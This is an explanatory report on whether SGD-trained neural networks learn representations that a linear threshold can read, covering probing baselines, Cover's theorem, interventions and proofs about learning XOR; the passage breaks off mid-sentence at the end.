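# Do neural networks trained by gradient descent learn representations in which a simple threshold is enough?

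## What it means for a threshold to be enough

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Given an input such as a photograph or a sentence, a layer with $d$ units produces a list of $d$ numbers called its activation vector, written $h$ below. The weights start random. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then trains the network by repeatedly drawing a small sample of data, calculating how each weight affects the error on that sample, and slightly adjusting every weight in the direction that lowers the error.

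The error usually depends only on the network's final output. Nothing in the procedure explicitly asks for activation vectors that a person could make sense of, and yet researchers often find that a very simple rule is enough to read something meaningful off them. A threshold rule computes one number and answers yes if it exceeds a cutoff. With one weight per unit and a cutoff $b$, the rule is

$$w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d > b.$$

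The points $h$ in $d$-dimensional space where $w \cdot h$ equals $b$ form a flat surface (a line when $d$ is 2), and the rule classifies a point by which side of the surface it is on. Two classes are linearly separable if some choice of $w$ and $b$ puts them entirely on opposite sides.

Rosenblatt (1958) proposed a hypothetical nervous system, the perceptron, to explain how a brain might store information and how stored information might influence behaviour. In machine learning, "perceptron" now refers to the threshold rule together with a procedure that learns $w$ from labelled examples. The procedure finds a separating $w$ after finitely many corrections whenever one exists. When none exists, more training cannot find one. This is the reason for adding layers, since the earlier ones can rearrange the data so that a threshold suffices at the end. The subject of this report is whether SGD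 produces such an arrangement, and in which layers and for which concepts.

Researchers usually test whether a threshold is enough with a linear probe. They freeze a trained network, run labelled inputs through it, record the activation vectors at one layer, and fit $w$ and $b$ to them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio with an influential early version from 2017.

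### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who writes that a network "linearly represents" squares could mean any of the following.

- Separability: some $w$ and $b$ split the activation vectors of squares from those of other shapes.
- Shared direction: turning a circle into a square moves $h$ the same way whatever the shape's colour or size.
- Single-unit cutoff: one unit is enough, so that $w$ has a single nonzero entry.
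- Use: the network itself relies on the direction, so that moving $h$ along it changes the output as a change of shape should.

A layer can have a single-unit cutoff without a fully shared direction, or a shared direction without a single cutoff that works, so these claims don't form a ladder in which each contains the ones above it. Suppose a layer has two units, with red circles at (0, 0), red squares at (2, 1), blue circles at (0, 4) and blue squares at (2, 3). A cutoff of 1 on the first unit separates the squares from the circles. But the step from circle to square is (2, 1) for red shapes and (2, −1) for blue ones. The cosine between those steps, known as the concept's parallelism score, is 0.6, where a fully shared direction would score 1. Now suppose instead that the shapes lie on a line, with red circles at 0, red squares at 1, blue circles at 5 and blue squares at 6. The direction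 from circle to square is the same for both colours, but no single cutoff separates the shapes, because the right cutoff depends on the colour.

Whether we should expect a threshold on a single unit to be enough depends on the part of the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a function like ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating the axes would change the computation. In such a layer, one unit can sensibly stand for one concept. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also carry a running sum from layer to layer, called the residual stream, where no operation singles out the axes. A concept can lie along any direction in that space, so a researcher who inspects one coordinate at a time has no particular reason to expect to find it.

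None of the first three properties shows that the network uses the concept. For separability, take three inputs whose activation vectors in a two-unit layer don't fall on one line, and label each by tossing a coin after training has finished. A line can reproduce any of the eight possible results, so the label is always separable, but the network can't be using a label that didn't exist during training.

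A layer can have a shared direction for shape that has no effect on the network's output. Let $s$ be 1 for squares and 0 for circles, let $c$ be 1 for blue and 0 for red, and let the layer hold $h = (s + c,\; s - c)$. Changing a circle to a square adds (1, 1) to $h$ for both colours, so the parallelism score is exactly 1. If the network's output only needs to indicate colour, it can be $h_1 - h_2 = 2c$, which does not depend on $s$, so pushing $h$ along the shape direction does not change the output.

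Suppose a unit is active only for squares, and every weight leading out of it is zero. A probe that applies a cutoff to that unit identifies squares perfectly, even though deleting the unit changes none of the network's outputs.

We can distinguish these cases from real use only by intervening, that is, by changing the activations during a run. Lee and colleagues distinguish representation formation (whether a linear rule can recover the concept from $h$) from representation use (whether the rest of the network computes with it), and complain that the literature often conflates them. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that must both predict the concept and causally affect its expression.

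A probe's $w$ and an intervention vector $v$ that a researcher adds to $h$ are both lists of $d$ numbers, but they behave differently when the units of measurement change, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If someone multiplies a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and divides its outgoing weights by ten, the network still computes the same function. Suppose the step from circle to square was $v = (1, 1)$ and the probe was also $w = (1, 1)$. After rescaling the first unit this way, the step is (10, 1) and the equivalent probe is (0.1, 1), so the cosine between them falls from 1 to about 0.2. The same rescaling raises the parallelism score in the earlier example from 0.6 to 0.995. Yao and colleagues argue that a quantity that changes while the network's function stays the same reflects how someone wrote the network down,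 so cosines between directions need some care wherever the architecture permits this rescaling.

### Why the last layer proves little

The final step of a two-class classifier is itself a threshold rule: the network predicts one class if a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations exceeds a cutoff, and the other class otherwise. If it gets every training example right, the classes are linearly separable in that layer, because the network's output weights and cutoff separate them. If it gets 97% right, a linear rule with 97% accuracy exists, so high separability in that layer shows only that training succeeded.

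With more than two classes, the network computes a score $w_k \cdot h + b_k$ for each class $k$ and picks the class with the highest score. For any two classes $j$ and $k$, the threshold rule $(w_j - w_k) \cdot h > b_k - b_j$ then separates the inputs from those classes that the network classifies correctly. But a single threshold may not separate one class from all the others. For example, if three classes lie along a line, the network can classify the middle one correctly even though no single threshold separates it from the other two.

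Language models have the same structure. They assign a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, a word or piece of one) by comparing the final vector $h$ with an output vector $u$ for each word. Lee and colleagues spell out the consequence:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}).$$

So the difference between the model's scores for any two next words is, by construction, a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. Two theoretical accounts of linear structure in language models from 2024, one by Kiho Park and co-workers and the other by Yibo Jiang and co-workers, start from this formula. Lee and colleagues object to citing them as support for claims about intermediate layers, because the derivations cover only the last layer.

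Probes and interventions tend to work best around the middle of a language model. In one comparison that Lee and colleagues describe, covering refusal, sycophancy, hallucination and several other behaviours, both were most effective at layer 15 of 28. But several of the clearest non-linear representations were found in the last layer. Nobody has a good explanation for this, and the survey lists it as an open problem.

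A threshold rule is therefore much more informative if it works in an earlier layer, or for a concept that was not among the training labels. But it also has to work on inputs that were not used to fit it, because of a combinatorial result from the 1960s.

### Cover's count

There are $2^N$ ways to label $N$ points yes or no. How many of them can a threshold rule reproduce? Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the answer for rules with the cutoff fixed at zero:

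$$C(N, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The theorem assumes the points are in general position, meaning no $d$ of them are linearly dependent. Points drawn at random from a smooth distribution satisfy this with probability one. A free cutoff counts as one extra dimension.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Start with $N$ points and add one more. For some separable labellings of the old points, a separating surface can pass exactly through the new point. Tilting it very slightly one way or the other gives the new point either label, so each of these labellings turns into two. Every other separable labelling forces the new point's label and stays one. Making the surface pass through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so $C(N, d-1)$ labellings are of the doubling kind. Hence

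$$C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d-1),$$

and unwinding this down to a single point, which has two labellings, produces the sum.

For four points in a plane with a free cutoff, $d$ is 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the missing two labellings are those that put each diagonal pair of corners in a class of its own. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, which a network needs a hidden layer to solve.

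Dividing $C(N, d)$ by $2^N$ gives the fraction of labellings that are separable, which equals the chance of getting at most $d - 1$ heads in $N - 1$ tosses of a fair coin. For a layer of 4,096 units, an ordinary width for a language model, and 5,000 inputs with random labels, a labelling fails to be separable with the same probability as getting 4,096 or more heads in 4,999 tosses. The expected number of heads is about 2,500, with a standard deviation of about 35, so 4,096 is about 45 standard deviations above the mean, and practically every random labelling is separable. At 8,192 points, twice the dimension, the fraction is one half, and by 9,000 it is below one in $10^{16}$. Cover concluded that a threshold rule has a natural capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight.

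So a probe that sorts 5,000 training sentences into true and false without a single error, in a layer of this width, has shown next to nothing. It could have done as well with labels from a coin. (Control tasks, which have the probe learn arbitrary labels on purpose, turn this worry into a measurement.)

Cover also worked out what such a fit implies for a new point. The point is ambiguous if one surface that fits the training data puts it on the yes side and another puts it on the no side. Averaged over all separable labellings, with a free cutoff, the fraction of new points that are ambiguous is $C(N, d)/C(N, d+1)$. For 5,000 points in 4,096 dimensions this is almost exactly 1, so nearly every new point is ambiguous. Even with ten times as many points as dimensions, roughly one new point in nine is ambiguous if the labels are still separable.

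Cover's analysis is too pessimistic about real networks in some respects. Cover explicitly set aside the tendency of examples to cluster by category and training methods that place the surface midway between the classes, both of which help a probe on new data. Real activation vectors also aren't in general position. They often lie close to a surface of much lower dimension than the layer, which makes random labels harder to fit than the formula predicts. The count is best treated as a warning that width alone can make classes separable, so a probe should at least be tested for accuracy on held-out inputs.

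Separability on new data doesn't always show that SGD made a concept separable. Cover showed that the same count applies after any fixed set of measurements on the input, provided the measurements are in general position. For example, 100 pixel values, their squares, their pairwise products and a constant make 5,151 numbers per image. A threshold on these numbers can typically fit around 10,300 random labels and can draw curved boundaries in the original pixel space, though no training went into the measurements. A wide layer with random weights offers a similar expansion, so a concept that is separable in a trained network may have been nearly as separable before training. Crediting SGD requires a comparison with the same probe on the untrained network or the raw input.

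### The linear representation hypothesis

The general claim behind most of this work is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues trace the current use of the phrase to a 2022 paper on toy models by Nelson Elhage and co-workers, and count 11 papers using it in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Following Lewis Smith, they distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, that some are.

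The strong form commits its holders to quite a lot. In the version that Barez and colleagues give, the whole activation vector is approximately a sum,

$$h \approx \alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \dots,$$

with one fixed direction $\phi_i$ per feature and a strength $\alpha_i$ that depends on the input. This goes well beyond separability. A threshold only has to get yes and no right, whereas here each feature must contribute along the same line every time, in proportion to its strength. A single feature that a network demonstrably stores in some other shape is a counterexample, and researchers have found several, including days of the week arranged in a circle.

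The weak form has the opposite problem. A single success confirms it, and a defender can dismiss any failure by replying that the failed feature wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues doubt that it counts as a hypothesis as it stands. They propose making each claim about one specific case, with a fixed model, layer or other location, feature, and evaluation data distribution. The feature counts as linearly represented there if some weights $W$ and offset $b$ exist for which $Wh + b$ predicts it with an average error, over that distribution, below a stated tolerance. The claim that the model uses the feature is separate, and requires a specified intervention with a specified effect on the output.

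They insist on all four because changing one can reverse the result. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved about 75% of analogies like "man is to woman as king is to queen" in one test by adding and subtracting vectors. On a larger and more varied benchmark, it solved fewer than 30%. The feature's definition matters as much as the data. One study uses "gender" to mean the difference between "king" and "queen", and another uses it to mean bias in sentences about nurses, so a direction that captures the first is no evidence about the second.

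This seems right, though the definition leaves a lot to the experimenter. If the "data distribution" is in practice the same 5,000 sentences that the probe was fitted to, Cover's count guarantees a pass for almost any labels. The experimenter also chooses the tolerance, so a probe with 90% accuracy can count as a success or a failure. And the narrower each claim becomes, the less we can learn from it about what SGD tends to do in general. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings and reject it as a universal law. Neither survey can derive from theory which settings those are. Lee and colleagues list as their other open problem why linear representations arise for some combinations of model, layer, feature and dataset but not others.

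## Part-of-speech probes and random labels

A part-of-speech tag gives the grammatical role of a word, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Language models are trained to predict words without being given these tags, yet by 2019 several groups had trained probes that recovered the tags from the models' activations almost perfectly. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether this accuracy showed that the models represented parts of speech or only that the probes had learned the tags themselves. Testing on new sentences doesn't settle this, because most of the words in them also appear in the training sentences, and a probe can do well by identifying a word such as "walk" and memorising its usual tag.

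The experiments used ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers of LSTM units, which process a sentence one word at a time and store information about the words already processed. The labelled text was the Penn Treebank, a collection of news articles in which each word is tagged with one of 45 parts of speech. Each probe received a word's activation vector from ELMo's first layer and predicted the word's tag. The linear probe scored each tag with one weighted sum of the activations. The multilayer probes first passed the vector through one or two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units.

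For comparison, Hewitt and Liang built a control task. They drew a random tag for each distinct word and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, so that "walk" might be a plural noun everywhere and "the" a past-tense verb. Grammar is no help here. The probe has to work out which word it is looking at and remember an arbitrary label for it. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones. Hewitt and Liang report these percentages:

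| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised the probe's accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and by more than 21 points on random labels. This supports linear readouts, since a linear probe could recover almost everything about the tags that a multilayer probe could. Even a rank-10 linear probe, which uses only ten weighted sums, reached 97.0% on the real tags. But the plain linear probe also got 71.2% on the random labels, so even a linear probe's high score is not enough on its own to show what the representation encodes.

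The results were less clear on a harder task, in which the probe had to find, for each word, the word it grammatically depends on. A bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their activations, reached 89.0%, and a probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3%. But the probe with a hidden layer scored 93.0% on the matching control task, so its selectivity was negative. Hewitt and Liang still concluded that the bilinear probe could not extract some information about sentence structure.

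Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies one to part-of-speech tags in the MasakhaPOS dataset for the same reason.

### Does a probe have to be simple?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. If probing measures how much information the activation vector $R$ carries about the tag $T$, the natural quantity is the mutual information,

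$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag in bits and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the vector. A probe's average prediction error, measured in bits, is never below $H(T \mid R)$. So every probe underestimates the information, and a deliberately weakened probe underestimates it more.

They then argued that a perfect probe would reveal something about English but nothing about BERT, another 2018 language model. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so the vectors can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, which is a mild assumption, the vectors contain exactly as much. Hewitt and Liang had also noticed that the vectors preserve the sentence, but they concluded that the probe must be restricted, because a strong enough probe can learn any task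 from such vectors.

Pimentel and colleagues also objected to selectivity. The ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves a lot of memorising. Hewitt and Liang's multilayer probe often tagged "Systems" in company names as a plural, and they suspected that it was combining features that the linear probe could not combine. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the way to fix a probe's mistakes is to use a more accurate probe.

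Pimentel and colleagues' own experiment suggests why measuring total information isn't enough. They estimated how much information about parts of speech BERT and fastText carry in eleven languages, training 50 multilayer probes for each estimate and keeping the best. FastText assigns each word one fixed vector, whatever the sentence. BERT's estimate was higher in only five languages. In Turkish it was lower by 4.2% of the total uncertainty about the tags. The true amount can't be lower for BERT, because its vectors also determine which word is present, so the probes failed to extract information that was there. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that "ease of extraction" matters and asked others to define it rigorously.

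Restricting the probe to a threshold on a weighted sum is part of the claim that a threshold is enough. We already know that the sentence determines the tag. We want to know whether training has arranged the activations so that a weighted sum can pick out the tag, and a more powerful probe would test something else. The restriction is also natural, because an ordinary next layer starts by computing weighted sums.

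A further weakness of selectivity is that accuracy on random labels partly reflects how easily a probe can read a word's identity from the layer. Hewitt and Liang attributed this accuracy to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions that assumption after a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, even though other tests had suggested it was the most selective probe. Hewitt and Liang's own figures also cast doubt on the assumption. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy shows that the same kind of linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags from ELMo's first layer and 65.2% from its second.

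### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, tried to measure ease of extraction directly. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block without any model. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, since a label costs few bits if the probe gave it a high probability. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ possible labels and $t_1$ examples in the first block, the total is

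$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i}\log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1),$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks. A probe that needs most of the data before it becomes accurate pays for this in all the early blocks, even if its final accuracy is excellent.

On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers needed 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones, with accuracies of 97.5% and 91.9%. On the word vectors that ELMo starts from, before any context comes in, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits and the real ones 173. A second method, which explicitly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results. On these word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, but the description length was never shorter for them.

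This answers much of the complaint that nobody had defined ease of extraction. Alice and Bob still have to agree on a kind of probe before they start, and the ten designs were all networks with one or two hidden layers. A short code from such a probe shows that the tags are easy to learn from the vectors, but one still has to fit a linear probe to find out whether a weighted sum is enough to recover them.

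### Probing a network that nobody trained

Another baseline keeps the real labels but replaces the trained network with an untrained one. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, fitted probes with one hidden layer to an LSTM with random weights. With all the labelled data, the untrained LSTM came within 3 percentage points of their best trained language model's part-of-speech accuracy. On a finer task with 1,327 tags that describe how each word can combine with its neighbours, the gap was 8 points.

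The random network's advantage disappeared when Zhang and Bowman gave the probe 1% of the data. The random network then did worse than assigning each word its most frequent tag, whereas the best trained model lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on the finer tags. They suspected that random layers preserve the identities of nearby words, so that a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations go with which tag. To check, they trained probes to name a neighbouring word, and the random network beat every trained one.

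A linear probe also does well on random layers. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained LSTM, and the probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 97.2% for ELMo's trained first layer and 96.6% for its second. Training the LSTM layers therefore added less than one point. The word vectors themselves were trained, so this isn't a baseline for SGD as a whole. Training made a larger difference in finding the word on which another depends, where the bilinear probe scored 79.9% on the untrained layer and 89.7% on the trained first layer.

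Description length separates the two kinds of task further. In Voita and Titov's version of this test, sending part-of-speech tags took 462 kilobits from the word vectors alone, 294 after randomised LSTM layers and 192 after trained ones, so random mixing of neighbouring words gave over 60% of the reduction achieved by trained layers. For labelling whole phrases, such as noun phrases, the figures were 1,149, 1,081 and 570, and random mixing gave about 12% of the reduction. Phrase labelling therefore seems a better test of what SGD does to a network's layers than part-of-speech tagging.

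### Removing what the probe reads

None of these baselines tests whether the network uses the tags. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed them from BERT and looked at what happened to its word predictions. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the removal is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w,$$

after which $w \cdot h'$ is zero for every input. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common tag. As a control they removed the same number of random directions.

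Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information required deleting 585 of the 768 dimensions. This reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting words in the final layer from 94.12% to 12.31%, while removing 585 random directions reduced it to 56.47%. A large part of the damage therefore came from deleting most of the vector, but removing these particular directions lowered accuracy by a further 44 points. The evidence is clearer with a coarser set of 12 tags, where removing 264 directions reduced accuracy to 61.92% and removing the same number of random directions reduced it to 89.65%. It would also be misleading to speak of a single part-of-speech direction, because many other directions still carried the tags after the first probe's directions were removed.

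Linear probes found the beginnings and ends of phrases with 85.12% and 83.09% accuracy, where always giving the more common answer would score about 59%. Yet removing this information slightly raised the model's accuracy, from 94.00% to 94.21% and 94.32% respectively. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with the damage from removal.

BERT may still use phrase boundaries, since in that experiment it could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase ends lowered prediction accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. Their method also erases only what a linear probe can find, and it may remove correlated properties along with the intended one. After they removed the coarse tags from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later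 layers recovered most of their accuracy. The later layers had presumably rebuilt the tags from information the removal missed, so unchanged behaviour is weaker evidence than changed behaviour. A natural next step is to alter a property instead of deleting it, as *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) does, and check whether the output changes in the predicted direction.

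### A map that can match anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that the dispute over probes also applies to interventions if they are allowed to be complicated. Interventions had seemed to avoid the dispute because they test the network's own behaviour, whereas a probe can memorise labels.

They studied a method that tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. In a sentence such as "Ann and Bob found a key, and Bob gave it to", the right continuation is "Ann". A simple algorithm stores one variable, whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and outputs the other name. To look for this variable, a researcher transforms a layer's activation vector with an invertible map, replaces some of the coordinates with those from a different sentence, applies the inverse map and runs the rest of the network. The map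 is a good match if the network outputs the name that the algorithm would output with its variable set to the value from the other sentence. Gradient descent trains the map to produce this output, while the network's weights stay fixed.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, then a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

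- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- different inputs always produce different activation vectors, in every layer;
- every layer has some activation vector that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table, like the one in the control task. Because each input produces a distinct vector, the map can identify the input and rearrange the space to fit whatever algorithm the researcher has in mind.

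In practice, Sutter and colleagues didn't need the last assumption. Using Pythia, a family of small language models, they found near-perfect matches in networks with random weights. The version with 410 million parameters begins to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every step they tested, including step zero. Linear maps approached a perfect match only late in training and roughly followed the model's performance on the task. Contrary to the theory, in one experiment on a small network even the nonlinear map reached only about 50% on one of three algorithms. They suspect that the map was too small.

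So an intervention gives evidence that the network uses a representation only if the map is too simple to perform the task itself. Linear maps seem to meet this condition better than multilayer ones, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formalize that intuition, and their linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did. A linear map will also miss anything the network stores nonlinearly.

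### Checks for a probing result

Anyone who claims that SGD made a concept readable by a threshold, and that the network uses that concept, should be able to report four things.

1. **Control labels.** The same probe should do much worse on arbitrary labels that it could only memorise. The gap matters more than the raw accuracy, and description length is worth adding where two accuracies are close.
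2. **An untrained baseline.** The probe should do clearly better on the trained network than on the same architecture with random weights. If the baseline keeps trained word vectors, the comparison credits only the layers above them.
3. **Held-out conditions.** Cover's count already calls for new inputs, and the test should also leave out whole words, names or topics. The nonlinear maps on random Pythia models passed an ordinary test on new sentences, and failed once the test sentences contained only names that were absent from training.
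4. **An intervention.** Changing the activations along the probe's directions should change the output as predicted, and by more than an equal change along random directions. Researchers have done this with the board squares inside a network trained on the game Othello.

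## XOR and parity in small networks

The XOR of two bits is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, which is one of the two labellings of a square's corners that Cover's count leaves out. To compute XOR, a threshold rule $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > b$ would have to output 0 at (0, 0), so $b \ge 0$, and 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so $w_1 > b$ and $w_2 > b$. Adding the last two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2b \ge b$, so the rule would also output 1 at (1, 1), where XOR is 0.

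Two hidden ReLU units are enough to fix this:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

| Input | Hidden activations | $h_1 - 2h_2$ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The rule $h_1 - 2h_2 > 0.5$ classifies all four XOR inputs correctly. The hidden layer maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same point, which a line can separate from the points for (0, 0) and (1, 1) because the three points aren't collinear.

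This layer has separability but neither of the stronger properties. A cutoff on one ReLU unit can't compute XOR, here or in any first hidden layer, because the unit exceeds a positive cutoff exactly when the weighted sum of its inputs does. That would make it a threshold rule on the input. There is no shared direction either. When $x_2$ is 0, changing XOR from 0 to 1 moves $h$ by (1, 0). When $x_2$ is 1, the same change moves $h$ from (2, 1) to (1, 0), a step of (−1, −1). The parallelism score is −0.71, so the steps point in largely opposite directions even though one threshold handles both. (Data with two independent factors, such as shape and colour, contains an XOR of this kind too.)

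Someone who already knew the answer chose these weights. They show that a suitable layer exists, but not that SGD finds one.

### How SGD finds the features

Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that SGD finds a representation in which a threshold is enough for a version of XOR with many irrelevant coordinates. Each input has $d$ coordinates (from here on, $d$ is the number of coordinates, not hidden units), each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is $-x_1x_2$, which is +1 when the first two coordinates differ. The other $d - 2$ don't affect the label, and the network isn't told which two matter.

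The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. SGD trains both layers at once on a standard classification loss, with a fresh batch of slightly more than $d$ examples at each step. Training takes a number of steps proportional to $\log d$ divided by the step size, and uses $d$ times some power of $\log d$ examples in total. Glasgow showed that the average loss on new inputs after this training approaches zero as $d$ grows, so a threshold on the hidden layer classifies nearly all of them correctly.

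The data form four clusters in the first two coordinates. The label is +1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and −1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A hidden unit is useful if its incoming weights $w$ point towards a cluster whose label has the same sign as the unit's output weight $a$. Glasgow calls the part of $w$ along the useful axis the signal. With random starting weights, the signal makes up only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the length of $w$.

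In the first phase of training, the weights are small and the output is close to zero for every input. Each example's contribution to a unit's gradient is then scaled by a factor that depends only on the label, so the units evolve almost independently. To see why the signal grows, take an input $x = z + \xi$, where $z$ holds the first two coordinates and $\xi$ the rest, and pair it with $-z + \xi$. Both have the same label, because flipping both signs leaves the product unchanged. Their contributions to the gradient of the unit's first two weights cancel if both inputs activate the unit, and are zero if neither does. Only pairs in which exactly one input activates the unit change these weights, and the probability of such a pair is roughly proportional to $|w \cdot z| / \|w\|$, where $w$ is the unit's weight vector.

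So the larger the signal already is, the faster it grows. With step size $\eta$, one step changes it by approximately

$$\Delta w_{\text{signal}} \approx \eta\,\frac{|a|}{\|w\|\sqrt{2\pi}}\;w_{\text{signal}},$$

and the part of $w$ along the other axis of the same plane shrinks at the same rate. This is exponential growth, which explains why a component that starts at $1/\sqrt{d}$ needs only about $\log d / \eta$ steps to catch up. By the end of the phase, at least a tenth of the units have a dominant signal towards each of the four clusters.

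In the second phase, the network's output is no longer negligible, and SGD amplifies the useful units it has found. The output weight $a$ and the hidden weights $w$ each grow faster as the other gets larger. The useful units therefore outgrow all the others, so it is enough for a tenth of the units to be useful. The cluster that the network classifies least confidently has the largest loss, so its units grow fastest and the four clusters even out. Glasgow notes that the argument would fail if SGD trained only the hidden layer, because useless units might then grow about as fast as useful ones.

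If we ignore the small leftover components, each useful unit is active for only one cluster. Going from (1, 1) to (−1, 1) then switches off one group of units and switches on another, while going from (−1, −1) to (1, −1) involves two different groups. The two changes share no direction, so the parallelism score is 0. This is one of the few cases where there is a proof about ordinary SGD, and the layer SGD produces is one in which a cutoff on a weighted sum of units is enough, but a cutoff on any single unit is not.

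The proof needs large batches and covers inputs of ±1 but not Gaussian inputs. The number of examples is close to the minimum for any method that, like this one, treats all rotations of the input space alike. Glasgow showed that such a method gets at least 3% of new inputs wrong if it has fewer than about $d/\log^2 d$ examples.

### Learned and fixed features

XOR doesn't require a trained hidden layer, because the product $x_1x_2$, one of Cover's fixed measurements, separates the classes. But with $d = 1{,}000$ inputs there are 499,500 pairwise products, and training has to find output weights that select the right one.

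In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) turned this into a lower bound on the amount of data the neural tangent kernel needs. This kernel describes very wide networks whose weights barely move from their random starting values. Such a network is in effect a linear rule on fixed, random features. In their data, the first two coordinates are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) or (0, −1) for the other, which is XOR turned by 45 degrees. The remaining $d - 2$ coordinates are random noise. With up to $d^2$ examples, every predictor that the kernel can build from the training data has an error above some fixed constant. By contrast, the network that minimises the loss plus a small penalty on large weights has an error of order $\sqrt{d/N}$ after $N$ examples, if it has at least four hidden units. For $d = 1{,}000$, ignoring constants and logarithms, this network needs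 thousands of examples, while the kernel needs more than a million.

Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of random features. Four well-chosen units solve the task, but the kernel has infinitely many features and can't concentrate on the few informative ones, so it fits the training data using noise. The kernel result is a theoretical counterpart of probing an untrained network. However, their guarantee for the trained network applies to the best possible weights, and they showed that training reaches these only for a noisy form of gradient descent in infinitely wide networks. Glasgow's theorem gives a guarantee for ordinary training of a finite network.

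Both results assume a particular distribution of inputs. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proved an advantage for learned features whatever the distribution. The comparison uses dimension complexity: for a given class of functions, this is the smallest number of fixed features on which a threshold rule can reproduce every function in the class. In Barzilai's class the input consists of $m$ blocks of $m^2$ bits. Each function sets a condition for every block, of the form "these bits have these values", and answers yes if at least one block meets its condition. Any fixed set of features needs at least $2^{cm}$ of them, for some constant $c$. A two-layer ReLU network reaches an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in time

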